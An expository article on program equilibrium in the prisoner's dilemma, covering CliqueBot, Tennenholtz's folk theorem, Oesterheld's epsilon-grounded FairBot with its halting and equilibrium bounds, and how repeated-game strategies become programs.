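# Program equilibrium with simulation bots that stop at random

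## Games played by submitting programs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Players normally choose their actions directly. In a *program game*, each player instead submits a computer program, which receives the source code of the other programs and chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Cooperation can be stable in this setting even when it would not be stable if the players chose their actions directly. One family of programs achieves stable cooperation by running the opponent's code to find out what it does. With a small probability, these programs act without running anything, which prevents two of them from running each other forever.

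### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this literature starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with its structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. The game doesn't need that story, and in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes it with money instead. Each of two players either takes 1 for itself or gives the other player 3, and neither cares how much the other gets. Giving counts as cooperating (C) and taking as defecting (D). The table lists player 1's payoff first.

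| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Game theorists therefore say that D *dominates* C. Randomising with a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over actions, does not help either. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1 expects 3q from cooperating and 3q + 1 from defecting, so any probability player 1 puts on C lowers its expected payoff.

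A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is (D,D). Both players prefer (C,C), but from there either player can gain 1 by switching to D alone.

### Letting programs choose

The base game can be any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously. In the corresponding program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. With two players, player 1's program p1 takes p2 as input and outputs an action, and player 2's program p2 does the same with p1. The players then receive the payoffs that the base game assigns to those two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

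This game differs from the ordinary one because the programs can read one another. If they could not, submitting a program would be equivalent to choosing its output, and D would dominate as before. It is convenient to assume that each program can also read its own source code, but Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this assumption is unnecessary, because a programmer can always write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

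Programs may also need to randomise. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) keep every program deterministic but give it an extra input, an endless sequence of numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A program that should cooperate with probability 1/4 cooperates if the first number is below 1/4. Because the random numbers are an input, a program that runs another program can choose which ones to pass on. This setup also precisely distinguishes shared randomness, where all programs receive one common sequence, from private randomness, where each receives only its own independent sequence.

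Then there is the problem of programs that never stop. A program stuck in a loop outputs no action, and the base game's payoff table has no row for that. Writers on the subject have dealt with this in different ways:

- Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used a programming language without loops, so that every program halts.
- Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps.
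- Oesterheld assumed either that programs halt or that a program that fails to halt counts as playing some default action, such as D.
- Cooper and colleagues left the payoffs undefined if the programs do not halt, and compared a player's program only with alternatives that halt with probability 1 against the others.

Under the last convention, a player might in principle benefit from using a program to threaten not to halt, so the definition of equilibrium has to exclude such programs. The choice of convention makes no difference for programs that only compare texts.

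Tennenholtz had in mind program games between software agents on the Internet, such as the proxies that bid on behalf of eBay users. Oesterheld told AXRP that program games are a fairly literal model of parties that design and deploy AI systems. For example, a charity could publish the source code of the system that manages its donations, and other donors' systems could read it. Cooper and colleagues add smart contracts, language models playing against each other with prompts serving as the programs, and some dealings between humans, such as mutually conditional commitments or institutions whose rules others can inspect.

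### CliqueBot

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares texts:

```
if the opponent's program is identical to this program: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

One program cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own. Howard called it MIRROR, Oesterheld has called it "Cooperate with Copies", and Cooper and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

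Suppose player 2 submits a different program instead. Its text differs from CliqueBot's, so player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, and something in between by randomising. Every deviation therefore gives player 2 at most 1, compared with 3 for submitting CliqueBot. This holds whatever the alternative program does, because player 1's program defects whenever the texts differ.

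The dominance argument still holds, since D beats C against any fixed action of the opponent. But in the program game, player 1's action can depend on the program player 2 submits. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative one. If both players submit DefectBot, the program that defects against everyone, neither can get a payoff above 1 by switching programs.

A program that stored a complete copy of itself for the comparison would have to store a copy of the copy, and so on. Howard solved this problem with a text in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the candidate text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. The only text that passes both checks is the two-part text itself. Howard also wrote the program in BASIC, with 18 lines of code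 followed by 18 lines of data that repeat the code.

### Where the idea came from

R. Preston McAfee found the result first, in an unpublished 1984 paper called "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard found it independently, and learned of McAfee's paper only when his own was about to go to print.

Howard wanted a model that would make plain the logic of an argument the psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport had put forward in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation will reason their way to the same choice, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will then do so too. Howard thought this "an unusual argument" that quickly raises questions about free will and backwards causation. He imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise each other as individuals but can recognise types, because each receives its opponent's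 program. He credited this idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads.

Howard calculated the scores for a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors each play everyone else once. Each MIRROR player scores 13 points and each defector scores 9. Howard used a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation; with 3, as in the table above, the scores are 17 and 9. The result depends on who is in the tournament. A single MIRROR among defectors would score no better than they do, because it would never meet another copy of itself.

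Ariel Rubinstein discussed self-recognising machines in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz, coming from computer science, arrived at the same program in 2004. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Oesterheld told AXRP that his impression is that researchers rediscovered the setting about three times, and that all the early papers contain the same copy-checking program. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, though, went beyond the prisoner's dilemma and asked which outcomes programs can sustain in games generally.

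### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Two definitions are needed to state the answer. The first concerns what the other players can do to punish someone. Player i's *minimax value* is

v_i = min over s_−i of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, s_−i),

where u_i is player i's expected payoff, a_i is one of its actions, and s_−i is a set of mixed strategies for all the others, each randomising independently. In words: the others pick the strategies that hurt player i most, player i responds as well as it can, and v_i is what it ends up with. In the prisoner's dilemma the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well, so each player's minimax value is 1. Payoffs are *individually rational* if they give every player at least its minimax value, and strictly so if they give every player more.

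The second definition is that payoffs are *feasible* if some combination of mixed strategies yields them in expectation. Which payoffs are feasible can depend on whether the players can coordinate their random choices. Suppose two players each say "left" or "right", with payoffs of 2 and 1 if both say "left", 1 and 2 if both say "right", and nothing if they differ. They can average 1.5 each by both following the same coin flip, but not by randomizing separately, because their choices would then sometimes differ. So 1.5 each is feasible *with correlation* but not without it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the same payoffs are feasible either way.

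Tennenholtz's theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible (without correlation) and individually rational. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*.

The proof generalises CliqueBot. Fix the mixed strategies that the players are to follow, one for each player, and write a single program that contains all of them. The program also contains, for every player i and every other player j, the strategy that j should use to hold i down to its minimax value. All the players submit this same text, and each copy is told which player it is acting for. It then compares the other players' programs with its own, one after another. If it finds a mismatch at player i, it plays its part in punishing i. If everything matches, it plays its own part of the agreed strategies. A player who deviates alone gets no more than its minimax value, and since the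 agreed payoffs were individually rational, deviating brings no gain. (If two players deviate at once, the program punishes whichever comes first in the numbering. Nash equilibrium only considers one deviator at a time, so this does not matter.)

The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then expects 1.5, half of the 3 it would receive if player 2 always cooperated. Player 2 expects 3.5, the full 3 from player 1's cooperation plus half of the 1 it gets by defecting. These payoffs are unequal, but both exceed 1, so some program equilibrium yields them. Player 1 can't gain by submitting another program, because player 2's program would then defect and leave player 1 with at most 1.

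If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only a quarter of the time, player 1 expects 0.75. This cannot be an equilibrium, because player 1 could submit DefectBot and get at least 1 whatever player 2's program does. For the same reason, it cannot be an equilibrium for player 1 to always cooperate and player 2 to always defect, which gives payoffs of 0 and 4. The boundary is where player 2 cooperates a third of the time, which gives player 1 exactly 1.

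The folk theorem shows which outcomes the players can agree on, but not which they will or should agree on. It also assumes that they have already agreed on the exact text of their programs. Tennenholtz's version doesn't cover correlated outcomes such as the shared coin flip, since his programs randomise separately. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues later gave a general folk theorem for correlated play in a broader model of commitments.

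### Two CliqueBots that differ by a space

If someone copies CliqueBot but leaves an extra space at the end of a line, the copy and the original both defect, because each compares its own text with the opponent's and finds a difference. The same happens if one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Each player gets 1, although both meant their programs to cooperate with similar ones.

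Howard had already noticed that inserting some spaces into a program produces a new type. Members of the population then cooperate within types and defect across them "although the differences between types are minute". He remarked that this also happens in the real world. Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on one text. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld worries about cases where people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, especially when the programs do much more than play the prisoner's dilemma.

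It is hard to make the comparison less strict without making the program exploitable. If a program checks only for a shared marker, such as a particular phrase in the code, an opponent can include the phrase and defect anyway. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, around 2014, in which many entries looked for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained such words and defected. Howard compared this weakness to the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with the label. A mutant that has the label but doesn't help can exploit the rest. CliqueBot avoids this problem because its label is the entire program. Howard suggested a compromise, in which a program would find the subroutine that its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma and compare only that with its own. Two large programs that differ everywhere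 else could then cooperate, though a stray space in the subroutine would still prevent it.

Another idea is to test whether the two programs are equivalent, even if their texts differ. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, consider this and note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. A further difficulty came up in the AXRP conversation. Even a perfect test of equivalence would tell CliqueBot and its respaced twin apart, because CliqueBot cooperates with the original text and defects on the altered one, while the twin does the reverse.

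Most later authors want a program to respond to what the opponent does, whatever its code looks like. Cooper and colleagues describe the aim as treating two programs the same if they act the same. This notion of robustness is fairly informal. Oesterheld told AXRP that nobody had turned it into a solution concept like Nash equilibrium, and that a game theorist who visited the poster for the 2024 paper found this strange. It is also unclear how forgiving a robust program should be, for example whether it should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, and by how much.

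The direct way for a program to respond to its opponent's behaviour is to run the opponent's program. Howard was the first to think of this, and he saw that if two programs run each other, neither ever produces an answer. He considered a program that runs its opponent for at most N steps, copies the opponent's action if one appears, and defects otherwise. This works against simpler opponents but fails against its own copy, because the copy needs more than N steps to finish its own N-step simulation, so both defect. Others have tried to avoid the regress with programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

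### Repeated games and the chance of another round

Repeated games are a much older setting in which players respond to each other's behaviour without any such regress, because each can look at what the other did last time.

If the players know that a repeated prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, they will defect in round 100 because no round follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Suppose instead that after each round the game ends with a fixed probability ε and otherwise continues. The players then never know in advance which round will be the last. The game lasts exactly t rounds with probability (1 − ε)^(t−1) ε, and 1/ε rounds on average. Each player's payoff is the total over all rounds.

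Two strategies for this game come up often. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Rapoport submitted it to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it earned the highest total payoff in almost all of them even though, as Howard noted, it can never outscore its opponent in a match. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game.

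Tit for tat and grim trigger both sustain cooperation when ε is small enough, which with the payoffs above means at most 2/3. Against tit for tat, a single defection brings 1 extra now but loses the opponent's gift of 3 in the next round, which takes place with probability 1 − ε. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, that is, if ε ≤ 2/3. Against grim trigger, a defection also brings 1 extra now, but both players then get 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is (1 − ε)/ε, so the expected loss is 2(1 − ε)/ε, which is at least 1 under the same condition. The size of the expected loss differs between the two strategies. At ε = 0.1, it is 2.7 against tit for tat and 18 against grim trigger.

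Repeated games have their own folk theorem, which predates Tennenholtz's. Roughly, the players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minimax value, if the chance of another round is high enough. The proof uses what van der Hoek and colleagues call trigger strategies, in which the players follow an agreed plan until someone deviates, and then hold that player to its minimax value. Tennenholtz acknowledged the resemblance. His programs can carry out the same threat in a game played once, because they can detect a deviation in another program's text before anyone acts.

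In a one-shot game, a program has no earlier round to respond to, but it can simulate its opponent and treat the simulated action as the opponent's last move. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) therefore compares its new program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise copies the opponent's simulated action, to tit for tat.

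## Cooperate with small probability, otherwise copy the opponent

The obvious program for copying an opponent's behaviour has no small probability in it:

```
run the opponent's program on this program
output whatever action it outputs
```

Running the opponent's program "on this program" means giving it this program's source code as input, so the simulated opponent faces the same program as the real one. Against opponents that don't simulate anything, the program works as intended. It cooperates with CooperateBot, defects against DefectBot, and cooperates 80% of the time against a program that cooperates 80% of the time. Oesterheld told AXRP that it would also work if the players moved one after the other. If player 1 submitted it first and player 2 could read it before replying, player 2's best reply would be a program that cooperates.

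If both players submit a program that always simulates the opponent and copies its action, player 1's program begins by running player 2's, which begins by running player 1's, and so on without end. Each run needs an action from the next run before it can return its own, so neither program ever finishes, however fast the computer is.

Even if the loop could be cut short, the program would have another, less visible problem. Two programs that each copy the other could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing in the code favours either outcome.

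### One extra line

The ε-grounded FairBot solves both problems:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program,
           and output whatever action it outputs
```

Here ε (epsilon) is a fixed number between 0 and 1, usually a small one. Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, and a run takes the first branch if its random number is below 0.1. Player 1's program might then run as follows:

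1. It draws 0.62, so it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated copy of player 2's program draws 0.35, so it runs player 1's program.
3. The simulated copy of player 1's program draws 0.04. It cooperates without running anything.
4. The copy in step 2 receives this C and outputs C. Player 1's real program receives that C and outputs C as well.

That took two simulations. Player 2's real program runs a similar process with its own random numbers. It might draw 0.07 and cooperate at once, or it might run thirty nested simulations first.

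Two copies always cooperate with each other. However deep the simulations go, the run at the bottom cooperates, and every run above it repeats the action it received. The parameter ε is the probability of cooperating *without running the opponent*, so a small ε does not mean that the bot rarely cooperates.

The same conclusion follows from an equation. Let x be the probability that the program cooperates against its copy. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise it cooperates with the copy's probability, which is also x. So

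x = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and if ε is above 0, the only solution is x = 1. With ε = 0 the equation becomes x = x, which every probability satisfies. This is the second problem of the naive program written as algebra. The extra line also makes the choice of opening action important: if the program *defected* with probability ε and otherwise copied, two copies would always defect.

### Halting and the number of simulations

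Let N be the number of simulations beneath player 1's real run. At least one simulation takes place if the real run doesn't stop at once, which has probability 1 − ε. At least two take place if the first simulated run doesn't stop at once either. Each run draws a fresh random number, so these chances multiply:

P(N ≥ n) = (1 − ε)^n.

A run that never halts must pass every level n, so its probability is at most (1 − ε)^n for every n. This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so the probability is 0. The same applies to player 2's run, so both programs halt with probability 1, although an endless run is still possible, just as a coin could come up heads forever.

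The expected number of simulations is the sum of these probabilities from n = 1 upwards:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.1, the expected number of simulations is 9. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, first put the figure at about 1/ε and then corrected it to (1 − ε)/ε. The expected number of program runs is 1/ε if the real run is counted too. Both players' programs have to run simulations, so a game between two copies takes 2(1 − ε)/ε simulations on average.

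Oesterheld's equilibrium result allows the two programs to use different values, ε₁ and ε₂, as long as at least one is above 0. So even the naive program, which has ε = 0, halts against an ε-grounded FairBot, because the simulations alternate between the two programs and the FairBot can stop the chain. If both players use 0.1, the expected number of simulations beneath player 1's run is 9. If player 2 uses 0 instead, it rises to 18, because only every other run can stop the chain.

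### When no other program does better

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, but that alone does not make them an equilibrium. Player 2 might be able to exploit player 1's FairBot by submitting a different program.

Suppose player 2 submits some other program, which defects against the FairBot with probability q. This program may read the FairBot's code, run it many times or search for proofs, but the FairBot's probability of defecting depends only on q and ε. Player 1's FairBot cooperates with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε, it simulates player 2's program and copies the result. So the FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)q.

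With the standard payoffs, player 2 receives 3 if player 1 cooperates, and adds 1 if it defects itself. Its expected payoff is

3 × [1 − (1 − ε)q] + q = 3 + q − 3(1 − ε)q.

Each unit of q adds 1 to player 2's payoff and subtracts 3(1 − ε), so defecting brings no net gain if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, which means ε ≤ 2/3. This is the same bound as for tit for tat in the repeated game. At exactly 2/3, player 2 gets 3 whatever program it submits. Below 2/3, player 2 gets 3 if its program never defects against the FairBot, as with CooperateBot, and less than 3 otherwise.

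Oesterheld gives the same range, stating that two ε-grounded FairBots form a Nash equilibrium and cooperate if both values of ε are between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is above 0. The calculation still holds if programs that don't halt count as defecting. If player 2's program sometimes runs forever, so does the FairBot's simulation of it, and we can include both failures in q as defections.

The FairBot's threat is milder than CliqueBot's, because the FairBot defects only about as often as its opponent does. If a program defects 5% of the time against a FairBot with ε = 0.1, the FairBot defects 4.5% of the time, and the program gets 2.915 on average instead of 3.

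### Other prisoner's dilemmas

Oesterheld's note covers only the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. For other payoffs, the bound has to be derived from the program's definition, and proportional punishment is not always enough.

Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Player 2's program again defects with probability q and player 1's FairBot with probability (1 − ε)q, each independently of the other. Adding up the four possible outcomes, player 2's expected gain over R is

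q × { (T − R) − (1 − ε)(R − S) + (1 − ε)q × [(P − S) − (T − R)] }.

The first term in the curly brackets is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and the second is the loss from cooperating while the FairBot defects. The third corrects for the games in which both defect, and it hardly matters when q is small. Small deviations therefore don't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − ε)(R − S).

(If the two sides are exactly equal, the third term decides.) Larger deviations need a check too, but only one. The expression in curly brackets changes along a straight line as q rises, so if it is not positive at q = 0 or at q = 1, it isn't positive anywhere in between. At q = 1 player 2 is submitting DefectBot, which gains nothing if

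εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R.

The FairBots are in equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. With the standard payoffs, each condition gives ε ≤ 2/3. The two conditions coincide because, with these payoffs, a player gains exactly 1 by defecting whatever the other player does, which makes the third term zero.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Axelrod used in his tournaments, the test for small deviations becomes 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), so ε can be at most 1/3. The test for DefectBot allows ε up to 1/2. Between these two values, the FairBot deters constant defection but not occasional defection. At ε = 0.4, for example, DefectBot gets only 2.6, while a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02.

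With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, no ε produces an equilibrium. A program that occasionally defects gains 4 for each successful defection and loses only 3 for each punishment. Deterring small deviations would therefore require 4 ≤ 3(1 − ε), but the right-hand side never exceeds 3. DefectBot still does badly when ε is small, since it gets little more than 1.

In general, some positive ε works exactly when T − R < R − S, or equivalently when 2R > T + S. Many definitions of the *repeated* prisoner's dilemma already include this condition, because without it two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the one-shot game, the condition excludes some payoffs at which other programs can sustain cooperation. For example, CliqueBot sustains cooperation when T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, since a player who deviates from it gets at most 1.

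### Two runs of the same program

In the last example, the trouble comes from the fact that player 2's program runs twice: once for real, and once inside player 1's FairBot. The two runs use different random numbers, so they can end differently. Suppose player 2's program defects one time in six, and ε is so small that one can ignore it. The outcomes are then:

| Player 2's real action | Player 2's simulated action, copied by player 1 | Probability | Player 2's payoff |
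|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 25/36 | 3 |
| D | C | 5/36 | 7 |
| C | D | 5/36 | 0 |
| D | D | 1/36 | 1 |

Player 2 gets 111/36 on average, about 3.08. If the simulated run always matched the real one, player 1 would defect exactly when player 2 did. Player 2 would then get 3 five times out of six and 1 otherwise, about 2.67 on average, and have no reason to deviate. But the runs are separate, so most of the defections by player 1's FairBot come in games where player 2's real program cooperates.

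Player 1 also averages about 3.08 here, because the second and third rows are equally likely and swap the players' roles. Player 2 is therefore not exploiting player 1. The result is an unplanned, random form of turn-taking, which gives both players a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation in this game. Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium, although that failure may seem less worrying when both players gain.

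With the standard payoffs, it makes no difference whether the two runs match. Player 2 gains 1 whenever its own program defects and loses 3 whenever player 1's program defects, and these amounts add up whether or not both defections happen in the same game.

Independence also matters for halting. In the setup of Cooper and colleagues, the FairBot has to pass random numbers to the program it simulates. If it passed on its whole sequence unchanged, every simulated copy would compare the same first number with ε, so the run would stop at once with probability ε and otherwise never stop. Dropping the first number before passing on the rest avoids this. Oesterheld models the random input as an endless string of bits. With ε = 1/8, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0, and a simulated run needs its own bits.

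The derivation of q also assumed that player 2's program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. This holds in the formal model, because a program receives only source code and random numbers, which look the same in both cases. On an actual computer, player 2's program might be able to read a clock or find out how deeply nested its call is. It could then cooperate whenever it detected a simulation and defect otherwise. A FairBot would cooperate with it every time, and player 2 would get 4 under the standard payoffs.

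A 2013 online tournament showed that simulating a random opponent can mislead a program, because the opponent may act differently in the actual game. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries all ignored the opponent's source code and acted at random, with the winner leaning towards defection. (This may be the tournament Oesterheld described to AXRP, although the published results don't match his memory of the winner.) A forum user who had entered a program, selbram, explained that many entries ran their opponents' code, and that a random program could happen to cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game. Some entries guarded against this but did no better than the random ones, which selbram attributed to the particular mix of opponents.

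The scores were close, at 39, 38 and 36 points, and selbram thought luck had helped. The result is also weak evidence about the FairBot's equilibrium, which concerns the best reply to one particular program rather than the average score against a mixed field. A FairBot can misjudge a random opponent in a single game, but over many games it defects against that opponent at close to the right rate.

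### Choosing ε

A large ε weakens the punishment, because the FairBot cooperates outright so often that its opponent's behaviour makes little difference. A small ε makes for long chains of simulations. For the standard payoffs:

| ε | Expected simulations in each player's run | DefectBot's payoff against the FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 |
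| 0.001 | 999 | 1.003 |

Two FairBots cooperate and get 3 each in every row, so a smaller ε doesn't help them against each other. It does reduce what an opponent gets by defecting, but the effect diminishes rapidly. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes eleven times as many simulations and lowers DefectBot's payoff by only 0.27.

Setting ε near its upper bound is risky if the players are unsure of the payoffs. At ε = 1/2, each program needs one simulation on average. The programs cooperate stably when the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, but not when they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. At ε = 0.1, they cooperate stably in both games.

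Some runs are also much longer than the average. At ε = 0.1, about one run in a hundred needs 44 simulations or more. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, which gives the bot as a few lines of Python, lists potentially long run times as one of its weaknesses. But the chance of a very long run falls quickly with length. If a tournament allowed 100 nested simulations and counted anything longer as a defection, a FairBot with ε = 0.1 would exceed the limit against its copy about once in 42,000 games.

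Filan told Oesterheld on AXRP that the chain of simulations seemed wasteful to him, since a proof-based program does the same amount of work to cooperate with its copy however small ε is. Oesterheld largely agreed, but thought a clever compiler could skip most of the work. If it recognised that both programs were ε-grounded FairBots, it could draw the depth of the chain directly from the distribution above and copy the C at the bottom that many times. Since copying C always gives C, it could also output C without sampling a depth.

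Filan suggested comparing the texts first and simulating only if they differ. He saw at once that this would gain little, because an extra space in the other program would make the bot simulate anyway. Oesterheld's version depends on how many kinds of program the compiler recognises. In both versions, failing to recognise the opponent only increases the running time, whereas CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with an opponent it fails to recognise.

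### FairBot, NicerBot and MimicBot

Oesterheld introduced the ε-grounded FairBot in *Robust program equilibrium* as a replacement for Tennenholtz's copy-checking equilibrium, which he considered too fragile to be likely in practice. *Theory and Decision* published the paper online in November 2018 and in print in 2019, and later papers cite it under either year.

Oesterheld credits an earlier forum comment that described an almost identical program called NicerBot. NicerBot also cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, but it gets this probability from a *reflective oracle* instead of running the opponent. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random in a way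 that avoids it.

NicerBot needs ε to rule out consistent answers other than cooperation. It would halt even without ε, because querying the oracle doesn't start a chain of simulations. But if two programs only matched each other's probability of cooperating, an oracle could assign them any common value. Filan made a similar point about the naive program on AXRP, saying that it could work with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle". With a positive ε, the common probability x must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x, whose only solution is x = 1, so two NicerBots cooperate with certainty. Against DefectBot, NicerBot defects with probability 1 − ε, as the FairBot does.

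Unlike a reflective oracle, the FairBot can be written as an ordinary program. A runnable version had come up even earlier, under the name MimicBot, in the discussion before the 2013 tournament. selbram described one of the entries, K, as a MimicBot with an additional check on how the opponent reproduced its own source code. Oesterheld's paper extended the construction to other strategies for repeated games.

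## Turning a repeated-game strategy into a program

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates when it doesn't simulate its opponent and copies when it does. Both choices suit the prisoner's dilemma, but other games may have no obvious cooperative action, and copying makes no sense if the two players choose from different sets of actions. *Robust program equilibrium* therefore leaves both choices open. The general program, for any game with two players, is the *ε-grounded π-bot*:

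```
with probability ε: play the opening action
otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program,
           call the action it outputs a,
           and play π(a)
```

The *policy* π assigns a response to each action the opponent might take. The opening action and the responses may be random, for example "cooperate with probability 1/3". The FairBot is the special case with opening action C and policy π(C) = C, π(D) = D. The general bot still runs at most one simulation before it responds, so two of them halt for the same reason that two FairBots do.

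An opening action and a response to the opponent's last action also make up a complete strategy for a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues call such strategies *myopic*, because they ignore everything except the opponent's last action. Anyone with a good myopic strategy can therefore turn it into a program. Oesterheld said on AXRP that tournaments have produced a lot of work on strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but he wasn't sure how much exists for other games.

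### The last round of an imagined game

Suppose both players submit π-bots with the same ε, and player 1's real program happens to need three nested simulations. The actions then come out in this order:

1. The deepest run is one of player 2's program. It stops without simulating and plays its opening action. This is round 1.
2. The run above it, of player 1's program, receives that action and responds to it. This is round 2.
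3. The next run, of player 2's program, responds in turn. This is round 3.
4. Player 1's real program responds to the action from round 3. This is round 4, the last.

Each run corresponds to a round of the repeated game, which Cooper and colleagues call the run's *time step*. A run that simulates nothing is on time step 1, and each level of simulation beneath a run adds 1 to its time step.

The number of rounds also has the same distribution as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The chain contains exactly n simulations, which corresponds to n + 1 rounds, with probability (1 − ε)^n ε. The programs draw their random numbers in reverse, from the real run back to the run for round 1, but this doesn't affect the distribution. A program also can't detect whether another run is waiting for its output, just as a player in the repeated game doesn't know whether another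 round will follow.

In the chain above, only one player moves in each round, but in a repeated game both players do. The missing moves come from the chain that starts with player 2's real program. If that chain also contains three simulations, the two chains together produce all eight moves of a four-round game. In the table, A marks the moves from player 1's chain and B marks the moves from player 2's chain.

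| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's move** | B | A | B | A |
| **Player 2's move** | A | B | A | B |

Each strategy responds only to the other player's move one round earlier, so A moves and B moves never depend on each other. The programs can therefore compute the two chains separately.

### What the programs earn

In the repeated game, let u₁ be a player's expected payoff in round 1, u₂ its expected payoff in round 2 if the game gets that far, and so on. The game reaches round t with probability (1 − ε)^(t−1), so the player's expected total is

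V = u₁ + (1 − ε)u₂ + (1 − ε)²u₃ + …

Now consider only the last round. Round t is the last one with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), so the expected payoff in the last round is

εu₁ + ε(1 − ε)u₂ + ε(1 − ε)²u₃ + … = εV.

If the real programs played exactly the last round of the repeated game, each player's expected payoff would be ε times its expected total in that game. Since the expected number of rounds is 1/ε, this equals the expected total divided by the expected number of rounds.

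The two chains stop independently, so player 1's real program may be on time step 3 while player 2's is on time step 12. At ε = 0.1, they are on the same time step in only about one game in 19. Each player's action has the same distribution as their last action in the repeated game, but the joint distribution of the two actions may differ.

The earlier game of saying "left" or "right" shows the difference. Player 1 gets 2 if both say "left", 1 if both say "right" and nothing otherwise. Suppose each player opens with "left" and afterwards says the opposite of what the other said last. In the repeated game, both say "left" in odd rounds and "right" in even rounds, so they always match. At ε = 0.1, the last round is odd with probability 10/19, and player 1 gets about 1.53 in it on average. The corresponding programs also say "left" with probability 10/19 each, but independently, so they match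 only about half the time and player 1 gets about 0.78 on average.

Cooper and colleagues give the exact correspondence between the program game and the repeated game for a later kind of bot that responds to the whole history. If the programs share one random sequence, so that they stop together, the expected payoffs in the program game are ε times those in the repeated game, whatever the payoffs of the base game. If each program has only its own randomness, as here, the theorem shows that each program's action, considered separately, has the same distribution as that player's last action in the repeated game. The payoff equation then holds if the payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action.

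The standard prisoner's dilemma is additively separable, because defecting always gains 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game is not separable, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

### Opponents of any kind

Player 2 may submit a program that isn't a π-bot. Suppose this program outputs each action with some fixed probability when it faces player 1's bot. Since every run draws from the same probabilities, the program corresponds to a repeated-game strategy that ignores the past and makes a fresh draw from those probabilities in every round.

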